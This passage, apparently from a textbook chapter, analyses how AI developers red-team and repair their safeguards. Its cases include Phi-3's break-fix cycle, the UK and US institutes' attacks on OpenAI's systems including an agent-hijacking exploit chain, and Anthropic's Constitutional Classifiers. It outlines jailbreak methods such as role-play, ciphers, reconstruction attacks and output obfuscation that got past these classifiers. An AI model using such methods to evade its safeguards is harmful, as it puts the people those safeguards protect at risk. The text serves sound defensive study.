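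All five methods increased false positives, though the retrained classifier did so only slightly. The researchers acknowledge that its rate was low partly because they trained and tested it on harmless requests from the same collection, so the result somewhat understates how often it would flag harmless requests from elsewhere.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers created the altered attacks in advance. Nobody studied the repaired classifier and tried to get past it, and Nasr and colleagues later showed how badly a defence can fail against someone who does this. Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid response is a poor choice as the only defence when one answer can cause serious harm, since the company may discover the jailbreak only after someone has used it. Rapid response suits misuse that takes many requests, because the company has time to act.

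Rapid response has since become part of developers' normal work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers advised the company on its ability to respond rapidly. The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report on Fable 5 is a recent example of rapid response.

### Microsoft's "break-fix" cycle

Developers can also repeat the whole process several times before release, as Microsoft did with Phi-3, a family of small language models. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, call this a "break-fix" cycle. The developers collected examples of safe behaviour, trained the models on them, and used benchmarks to choose promising versions. Microsoft's AI red team, which worked independently of the developers, then attacked those versions. The developers used the results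 to decide what to train on next, and repeated the cycle.

The red team imitated two sorts of user. One asked directly for harmful content, while the other used well-known jailbreaks, disguised requests in simple codes, or led up to a harmful request over several messages. After several rounds, the models produced 75 per cent less harmful content on average. This figure comes from the red team's own prompts, and the team's findings had guided the training, so it is weaker evidence than a result on held-out attacks.

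The Phi-3 models also refused many harmless requests. These are some of the results on XSTest:

| Model | Unsafe questions refused | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Meta's Llama 3 refused slightly more of the unsafe questions than Phi-3-medium did, but only about a fifth as many of the harmless ones, so a model can reach Phi-3-medium's level of safety without refusing as many harmless questions.

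In August 2024, Microsoft announced the Phi-3.5 models, and its red team tested one of them in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks in all four languages. However, testers who developed a role-play over several messages got sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language. The red team had already tried attacks over several messages on Phi-3, so the model was vulnerable to a type of attack the team knew about.

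Anyone can download the Phi models, so Microsoft can't rely on classifiers or bans to repair them after release. It can publish a safer version, but an attacker can keep the old one.

### "Penetrate and patch"

No number of rounds can show that a system has no flaws left. Computer security faced this problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the views of an expert panel on how to protect such a computer from one of its own users. (This was James Anderson, a consultant, and not the co-author of *Programming Satan's Computer*.)

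The panel doubted the value of tiger teams, because a team's results depended heavily on who was in it. If the owner repaired every flaw the team found, others might remain. If the team found nothing, the system's security state was still "unknown".

Anderson blamed the design process. Manufacturers had assumed that users would cause trouble only by accident, and had designed their controls for that. Without a precise model of what the system should prevent, nobody could tell where it needed controls or whether any were missing, and local patches could not fix that. The panel wanted designers to state the security requirements first, turn them into a model, and build the system from it.

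Karger and Schell (1974) examined Multics, a multi-user operating system, in *Multics Security Evaluation* because the Air Force was considering it for a computer that would hold both Secret and Top Secret information. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they recalled finding significant vulnerabilities even though Multics was more secure than other systems of its time. They considered it more important that they had subverted its protections with malicious software, such as a "trap door", a hidden way in. Patching programmers' accidental errors would not remove a trap door that somebody had planted.

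Repairs took time as well. In February 1974, Saltzer circulated *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, which listed confirmed flaws that still awaited repair at MIT. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994) described "penetrate and patch" as a mostly endless task, in which some repairs introduced new flaws.

The panel was right that finding flaws can't prove a system secure, but attacks on Multics also led to a better design. One attack exploited how the system handled arguments, the data one program passes to another. According to Multicians, a website about the system's history, this attack led Schroeder and Saltzer to propose hardware that would check arguments automatically. Honeywell built this into its next Multics machine, so programmers no longer had to remember each check.

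### Raising the attacker's cost

An early reply to the objection was that builders had nothing better yet. In *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues described penetration testing as a cost-effective way to improve systems until new designs arrived, such as the security kernel, a small core that controls access to everything else. Builders of language models are in a similar position, because they have no design that guarantees a model will refuse what it should.

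Bullwinkel and colleagues make a stronger case for repairs. They accept that nobody can make a system completely secure, and argue that defenders should aim to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair. Since a repair can create new risks, they also suggest "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together continuously.

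Bullwinkel and colleagues hope that builders will come to contain prompt injection as they have largely contained the buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold and overwrites whatever is next to it. Buffer overflows were a major problem in the early 2000s and still occur. The researchers credit the improvement to layers of defence and designs that put security first. That explanation supports Anderson's preference for design as much as it supports repeated patching.

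The argument about cost applies best to attackers who want money. A gang will give up on airline refunds if each one costs more to obtain than it pays. The man looking for his former partner doesn't make that calculation, and neither does someone who wants to commit mass murder. Making misuse harder still helps against such people, because they may run out of time, skill or patience, but the builder can't identify a level of difficulty at which they will stop.

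A builder also needs evidence that repairs have made the system harder to attack. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) regard red-teaming as potentially valuable but warn that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A company may repair twenty trivial flaws and still have a system that is just as easy to attack. Having skilled attackers try again after each set of repairs is a better test than counting them.

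### The UK and US institutes' work with OpenAI

OpenAI did this in 2025 with AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the fullest account.

In May, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf, in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI's team, which included specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI systems, looked for universal jailbreaks.

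OpenAI gave the team unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitored conversations for danger, so if a monitor caught an attack, they could see why and adjust the next attempt. OpenAI switched off account bans, along with some other safeguards when the testers wanted to examine one part of the system by itself.

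AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI set up special versions of the system to help AISI follow up on its findings.

AISI's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI's engineers responded to some by changing the product, and to others by correcting how the system enforced OpenAI's policies or by training the classifiers further on particular weaknesses. Tests of the complete product were especially useful because they revealed configuration gaps that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. A test of the model alone could have missed these gaps. Anthropic, which worked with the same institutes, went further in one case and redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness behind a universal jailbreak.

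OpenAI also used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks both to improve its monitoring and to measure the improvement. AISI's experience in later rounds is better evidence of improvement than results on that fixed set, because its testers kept developing new attacks.

CAISI worked on securing ChatGPT Agent against outsiders. It had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. In July, it found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under some conditions, these flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

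At first, CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. It then found a way to combine the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker redirects an AI agent. CyberScoop explains that the technique corrupts the information that guides the agent's behaviour. The full chain of exploits worked about half the time. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent to help find the vulnerabilities.

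CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. Such a quick fix shows the value of a direct line to engineers who can act on a report. OpenAI did not publish the details, so it is unclear how broad the repair was. The case also shows why a builder should be careful about giving a low rating to a flaw that seems impossible to exploit. If OpenAI had received the two vulnerabilities before anyone combined them with hijacking, it might reasonably have given them low priority.

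By the end, AISI judged that OpenAI's full moderation system had become substantially stronger. AISI's testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags while searching. AISI concluded that ordinary monitoring would probably detect a malicious person attempting the same search, and that OpenAI would eventually ban the account.

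This supports the argument about making attacks harder, but the evidence is limited. The judgement appears in OpenAI's account, which gives no figures for the hours or flags that an attack required. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short statement that refers readers to the companies for details. The institute also tested with bans switched off, so its conclusion about bans is a prediction. An attacker who spread the search over many accounts might avoid a ban for longer, but would lack the testers' inside knowledge.

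Later work confirmed that the safeguards were better but not secure. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) reported in December that the AI Security Institute (AISI) could still get past the safeguards of every system it had tested. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that several more developers signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. That month, AISI also announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes testing its safeguards.

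## One safeguard through successive rounds of attack: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The institutes that tested OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 also attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic has published results for several versions of this safeguard, showing what attackers found in each, what the company changed in response, and how much the changes helped.

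### Classifiers trained on written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a plain-English list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the permitted subjects include high-school chemistry and common medicines, while the forbidden ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

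The researchers had a helpful-only model write questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. They translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and added harmless material from outside contractors. They then trained two classifiers on this data, one for the user's message and one for the model's answer. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

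The output classifier has to work while the answer is appearing on the user's screen. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the system cuts the answer off.

### A prototype that refused too much

Anthropic first tested a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten of its CBRN questions. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues told the participants how the system was built. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if it contained at least half the relevant detail in a helpful-only model's answer.

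The researchers estimated from usage logs and the testers' own reports that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. This is presumably why they claim only "over 3,000 hours". None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five.

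The most successful testers mostly exploited the grader. Some reworded a question until it was almost harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to include enough of the right terms. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. They didn't count this against the classifiers, although a real attacker could also have used the error.

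Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need reliable help with many steps and couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. Their best tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60 per cent chance of such an answer at each of ten independent steps, he would get all ten only 0.6 per cent of the time. Assuming independence makes the defence look stronger than it is, because a method that works for one step may well work for the next. A patient attacker can also try again.

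The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website, so the bounty was weak evidence about any version that Anthropic could sell.

The researchers then built a usable version by expanding the list of harmless subjects, varying the training examples more and resetting the thresholds. The system with these classifiers blocked more than 95 per cent of held-out jailbreak attempts, while the model alone blocked 14 per cent. The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

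The 0.38 figure is uncertain because it represents only 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says the increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers in that test also covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the wider CBRN rules from the bounty, the system refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic.

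### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their four methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

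Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer contained enough detail, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live product it could have updated them or investigated accounts that kept triggering them. These are fair points, but a real attacker would have more than a week.

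Successful participants had used role-play, codes and ciphers, and harmless words in place of dangerous ones. The last two methods disguise the text itself, and later testers developed such disguises much further.

### Attacks that used the gap between two classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two classes of attack that got past the pair of classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user breaks a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, spreads them through a longer text, and has the model put them back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer.

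Suppose, as a harmless version of the second attack, that the man looking for his former partner arranges with the airline's chatbot that dishes will stand for cities and drinks for days of the week. The chatbot then writes "soup with lemonade", which he understands as Lisbon on Thursday. A classifier that examines only the answer would miss the travel details because the text reads like a lunch order.

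Both attacks worked because neither classifier had the whole conversation. The input classifier finished before the model began to reassemble the request, and the output classifier examined the answer without the message that explained how to read it. Sharma and colleagues had foreseen part of the problem and trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code, but this helped only when the message itself revealed the attempt.

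Such disguises can also make the model less competent. Without them, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. Under two of the attacks, it scored 32.3 and 49 per cent. Guessing would earn about 25 per cent, so the first attack left the model with little of its scientific ability. Cunningham and colleagues found the gap between these two scores worrying because it suggested that attackers could find other disguises that did less damage.

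### One classifier for the whole exchange

Anthropic replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier. It checks the user's message first, then checks the answer alongside that message, in batches of tokens as the model writes it. In the airline example, it would examine "soup with lemonade" alongside the instructions for decoding it. The researchers needed no new training method, because the existing kind of input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

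The researchers compared the two designs in further paid tests with eight questions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. Both systems were set to refuse the same share of a public collection of chatbot conversations, so the new one did not do better just by refusing more often overall.

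The rate of vulnerabilities per query fell by more than half, but the new design's count of two is too small to support a firm conclusion. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, which is within the 95 per cent interval for a count of two (roughly 0.2 to 7). If the two designs were equally easy to break, the new one would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities by chance about a quarter of the time.

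Testers also needed longer to defeat the new design, though the evidence for this is equally limited. Four attacks on the older system drew out answers to all eight questions at the half-detail standard, and these took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. The older system was protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer one Claude Opus 4, but Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

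### A cheaper classifier in front

The exchange classifier used 50 per cent more compute than the pair it replaced. To reduce this, the researchers built a two-stage cascade. A small classifier examines every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm leads only to a second check.

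The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about a tenth of the traffic on to it. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, though Anthropic could have cut compute threefold just by updating the larger classifier and the software around it.

Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. The conference abstract of an earlier version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* described the cascade as the "production-grade" system and reported that no attack had elicited answers to all eight questions as detailed as an undefended model's.

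According to a footnote in the fuller paper by Cunningham and colleagues, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's participants had found none in more than half a million queries. That result was accurate, but it measured only what the participants could do, and the outside experts were more skilled.

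### Linear probes

The small classifier was now responsible for about 77 per cent of the cascade's cost, because it had to examine everything. The researchers replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the protected model has already computed. As a language model writes each token, it produces a large set of internal numbers called activations, which it would normally use and then discard. The basic formula is:

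```
p = σ(W · ψ + b)
```

Here *ψ* is the list of activations from every layer of the model at the current token, and *W* is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results, and adds a constant, *b*. The function *σ* turns this total, *z*, into a probability, *p*, by calculating 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). During training, the researchers adjust *W* and *b* so that *p* is high for harmful exchanges and low for harmless ones.

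Suppose there were only three activations, with weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 1, and *b* were −3. Activations of 2, −1 and 0.5 give a total of −1.3 and a probability of 21 per cent. If they rise to 4, 1 and 1.5 as the answer continues, the total becomes 2.1 and the probability 89 per cent.

One odd token could raise the total enough to cut off a harmless answer, so the researchers average the total over 16 tokens during training. If 15 tokens score −3 and one scores 9, the average is −2.25, which gives a probability of about 10 per cent. The score of 9 alone would give nearly 100 per cent. The live system instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

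Training is also difficult because each example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring them as harmless. The researchers therefore weight each position in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is the averaged total at that position. If two positions in an exchange score −2 and 3, the second gets more than 99 per cent of the weight. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, but it still receives a large penalty for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

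Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe for Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. But only someone who runs the protected model can collect its activations, so an airline that rents a chatbot from another company usually couldn't build such a probe.

On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did nearly as well as the larger classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe examines all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent to the larger classifier for scoring. The decision on those exchanges depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55 per cent of the weight on the probe's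 and 45 per cent on the classifier's.

Anthropic says that an attacker can manipulate the model's final output more easily than its internal activations. The stored exchanges can't establish this, because the people who wrote them were not trying to fool a probe. The later red-teaming of the complete system is better evidence. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

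### How firm the improvements are

The intervals in this table come from the published counts, on the assumption that vulnerabilities turn up independently at a steady rate:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries | 95% interval | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 18.7 | 10 to 32 | 100 | 0.073% |
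| Exchange classifier | 8.8 | 1 to 32 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 8.8 | 3 to 21 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

All the intervals overlap. Even between the first system and the last, a difference this large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time if both were equally easy to break. The three later systems, which all examine the message and answer together, had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the first system, a combined count that low would occur a little under 5 per cent of the time. This is fairly good evidence for examining whole exchanges, but it can't show which of the three later systems is strongest.

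Anthropic also changed the test before trying the cascade. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for narrow ones, and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. Queries also vary in how much effort they take. Testers of the final system averaged one attempt every 32 seconds, so many attempts were probably small variations on the one before.

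The reduction in cost is much better established, because it doesn't depend on a few rare events. The final system costs about 40 times less than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the original pair of classifiers, which is the fairer comparison. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The earlier 23.7 per cent was for a different model, and the percentage depends partly on how expensive the protected model is.

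### Refusals in ten million exchanges

Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop. In ten million exchanges, these rates would produce 38,000 and 5,000 refusals, while the prototype's 44 per cent rate would have produced 4.4 million.

But the two percentages measure different things. The 0.38 figure was an increase over the model's own refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 0.05 figure was the share of queries that the final system flagged in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was a "shadow deployment", in which developers run a system on live traffic without letting it act. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own implementation of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073 per cent of queries. The final system's rate was about 32 per cent lower.

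The final system refuses more exchanges than the cascade, which would have refused 3,600, so some of its apparent gain in robustness may come from being stricter. The figures also don't show how many of the 5,000 refusals were mistakes, since some would block real attacks and others would fall within Anthropic's deliberate safety margin. If 100 of the ten million exchanges were real attacks and the system caught them all, 98 per cent of its refusals would fall on people who had asked for nothing harmful.

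### Who did the testing

Anthropic built these systems, wrote the questions, chose the grading standard and published the findings, so it had an interest in favorable results and many chances to influence them. It also disclosed several failures, including the software error, the universal jailbreak from the public challenge and the experts' success against the cascade.

Anthropic says that two outside bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, each evaluated several versions of the classifiers before it used them on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* says his team found attacks on the classifiers and helped to fix the weaknesses. Anthropic has since confirmed that the technique in UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* works against the classifiers, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that this technique reduces the model's abilities only slightly.

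Anthropic always meant the classifiers to work with other safeguards. Its safeguards plan of May 2025 paired them with more powerful offline classifiers, which look for successful and attempted jailbreaks without having to keep up with a live conversation.

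## Using red-team results to decide on release

In the last published test of Anthropic's classifiers, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Whether a model is fit to release also depends on how many people would try to misuse it, what they would gain, and how soon the company would notice. Somebody has to combine the test result and these other factors into an argument that other people can check.

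Engineers call such an argument a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The paper distinguishes two forms. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do anything dangerous enough to matter. In a control case, the developer accepts that it can, but argues that the safeguards will keep that ability from people who would misuse it.

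Red-team results matter much more in a control case. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, observed that companies had relied on their models' inability to cause serious harm until about May 2025. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their best models might give substantial help to extremists trying to make biological weapons, so their claims of safety in that field now depended on safeguards.

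### Five steps from a requirement to a decision

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends a five-step process. AISI wrote it for developers of the most advanced models, but the airline can use it too:

| Step | What AISI recommends | The airline's version |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | State what the safeguards must prevent, by whom, and on what assumptions | Someone who knows a passenger's personal details but doesn't have her phone cannot get her itinerary |
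| Plan | List the safeguards | A code check in the booking software, limits on each account, and regression tests |
| Evidence | Test the safeguards, and have outsiders do the tests or assess them | An outside team spends 40 hours trying to get an itinerary |
| Reassessment | Set times for testing again | New tests every three months and whenever the supplier changes the model |
| Decision | Judge whether the evidence and the plan for reassessment are enough, and write down why | The head of security signs a justification that a victims' charity has reviewed |

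The plan should cover safeguards within the system, safeguards that keep people out of it, and maintenance that keeps both working. AISI would also like developers to publish the final justification, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

Writing the requirement before the results are in protects the release decision from the pressure of a launch date. Suppose the airline's outside team gets one itinerary in 300 attempts. If the requirement is already written down, the airline has failed it and must postpone the launch. If there is no written requirement, a manager who has already booked the advertising can decide that one in 300 is good enough to launch.

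Compliance with the itinerary rule is unusually easy to judge because a single successful attack breaks it. Skilled testers nearly always find a way past a general-purpose chatbot's safeguards, so a rule against any jailbreak would block nearly every release. The developer therefore needs to decide how difficult misuse has to be, and AISI's five steps don't set that threshold.

### Turning testers' hours into expected damage

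*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help novices cause a large-scale disaster. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks of work. The developer has to defend the claims that the assistant adds to this risk only by helping novices along one known path, that its safeguards and procedures keep the added risk below a set limit, and that those safeguards will stay in place for as long as people can use the assistant.

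The evidence begins with a red team, whose testers each try to get as many harmful requests answered as possible. Specialists write the requests to represent what a novice would need to ask. A grader scores every answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with one from a helpful-only model. Each tester's results form a curve that shows how the number of requests answered changes with the hours spent evading the safeguards.

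Real bans would interrupt this work, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which determines how much time to add.

The developer then needs to know whether those hours would deter anyone. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk, *R*, like this:

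```
R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt
```

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a success. The function *f(t)* describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. The integral is therefore just the average chance of success per attempt. The developer calculates *R* with the protected assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the uplift. (The printed formula for the second case contains the success curve for an unprotected assistant. This must be a slip, because the uplift could then never be positive.)

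The red team's result comes in through one more equation:

```
p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)
```

A novice with an unprotected assistant makes *Q* requests a day, so *r* requests take *r/Q* days. Safeguards add *E(r)* days spent evading them. Under the equation, the novice reaches the same chance of success as without safeguards, but later, and more novices will have given up by then.

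### A worked example

Suppose 20 novices a year each spend 20 weeks trying to cause a disaster that would do $1 billion of damage. Each week of work adds 0.01 percentage points to a novice's chance of success without AI and 0.1 percentage points with an unprotected assistant. The unprotected assistant answers one useful request per working day.

The red team needed 24 hours of evasion per answer, and the ban test adds another eight, for a total of 32 hours, or four working days. Without safeguards, a novice gets one answer a day. Adding four days to each answer means the novice gets one every five days and makes a fifth of the progress.

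| | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.2% | 0.04 | $40 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 2% | 0.4 | $400 million |
| Protected assistant | 0.4% | 0.08 | $80 million |

The protected assistant adds $40 million a year to the expected damage. If the developer has set its limit at $50 million, it may release the assistant. Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile that permission is:

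| Change | Added damage a year |
|---|---|
| None | $40 million |
| Novices without AI are twice as likely to succeed | $0 |
| Twice as many attempts, or twice the damage from each success | $80 million |
| Novices evade the safeguards in half the testers' time | $93 million |
| The assistant is twice as helpful | $120 million |
| Somebody posts a universal jailbreak that also escapes the monitors, and nobody fixes it | $360 million |

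The posted jailbreak matters most because it spares all 20 novices the effort of evading the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more competent on average than individual novices, but that keeps the estimate sound only while each novice has to search for his own jailbreak.

The next largest change concerns how much the assistant helps, which jailbreaking cannot measure. That number and most of the others come from capability tests and expert opinion. The example safety case lists "expert assessment" as the evidence for several of its parts. A developer could spend heavily on red-teaming and still have an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three because the experts misjudged something that red-teaming doesn't measure.

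The model also gives unrealistic results when safeguards are very strong. If each answer took ten working days of evasion, the added damage in the example would be about minus $4 million, which implies that the assistant would protect the public by wasting novices' time. A real novice would stop using it and go back to his other sources, so a developer should treat any negative result as zero.

### How long a jailbreak may stay open

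To deal with posted jailbreaks, Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep paying people to attack the system after release. These people may search the internet and buy jailbreaks on the black market, as a criminal could. If the estimate is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

In the worked example, a month would be too long to leave the jailbreak open. While it is open, the added damage builds up at $360 million a year instead of $40 million, so a month would bring the year's total to about $67 million. The total would exceed the $50 million limit if the jailbreak stayed open for more than about 11 days.

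In a simulation that Clymer and colleagues ran with their own illustrative numbers, the risk exceeded the limit three months after the jailbreak appeared. In the worked example, novices get the same gain every week, so the risk jumps at once. If novices need months of preparation before they have any real chance of success, the risk rises more slowly and the developer has time to react. Clymer and colleagues call the month they use arbitrary, and concede that the method doesn't yet suit harms that someone could cause in days or with only a few requests.

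They also describe this as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Some of its six assumptions are false, such as that the number of attempts each year is fixed, though they argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious numbers. But overly cautious numbers can produce repeated false warnings, which the developer may start to ignore.

Despite these faults, the calculation is useful because the developer has to write down its assumptions. A critic who thinks there will be 200 attempts a year instead of 20 can change the number and see the result. Nobody can do that with a statement that "extensive red-teaming found the risk to be low". The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one option among several. Another is to argue that society can absorb the misuse, for example because utilities have already repaired the weaknesses that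 a model would help attackers find.

### What the law requires and what companies promise

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, document the tests and reduce the risks they find. The accompanying voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Neither law sets a required number of testing hours or a maximum attack success rate, and both largely leave each company to define the risk it will accept.

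OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers severe harms, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. It also promises to document why it considers the risk acceptable and what could foreseeably make that reasoning fail, as a good safety case would.

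But OpenAI doesn't put a number on "acceptable", and it uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold. Some judgement is unavoidable because test results often conflict, but it means an outsider could rarely prove OpenAI had broken the promise.

OpenAI's process for updating its report on a model also has a gap, because a new universal jailbreak may not trigger an update. OpenAI will decide every six months whether its most capable models need a new report in the EU. It considers one unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, and a jailbreak doesn't change them. OpenAI also promises an update when something materially undermines its case for the model, but its examples are changed capabilities, riskier uses and serious incidents. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, includes new ways around safeguards among the developments that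 call for new testing.

OpenAI (2026) says its approach is still founded on its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which includes practices that go beyond the law. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said the 2025 version set stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. AI Lab Watch's critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearer but objected that its sections on safeguards didn't specify how sure the company had to be that the safeguards worked. The reviewer thought it wasn't much of a commitment without that.

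OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026. Earlier that month, it had said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its Astra model. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring added about 20 per cent to its computing load. In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

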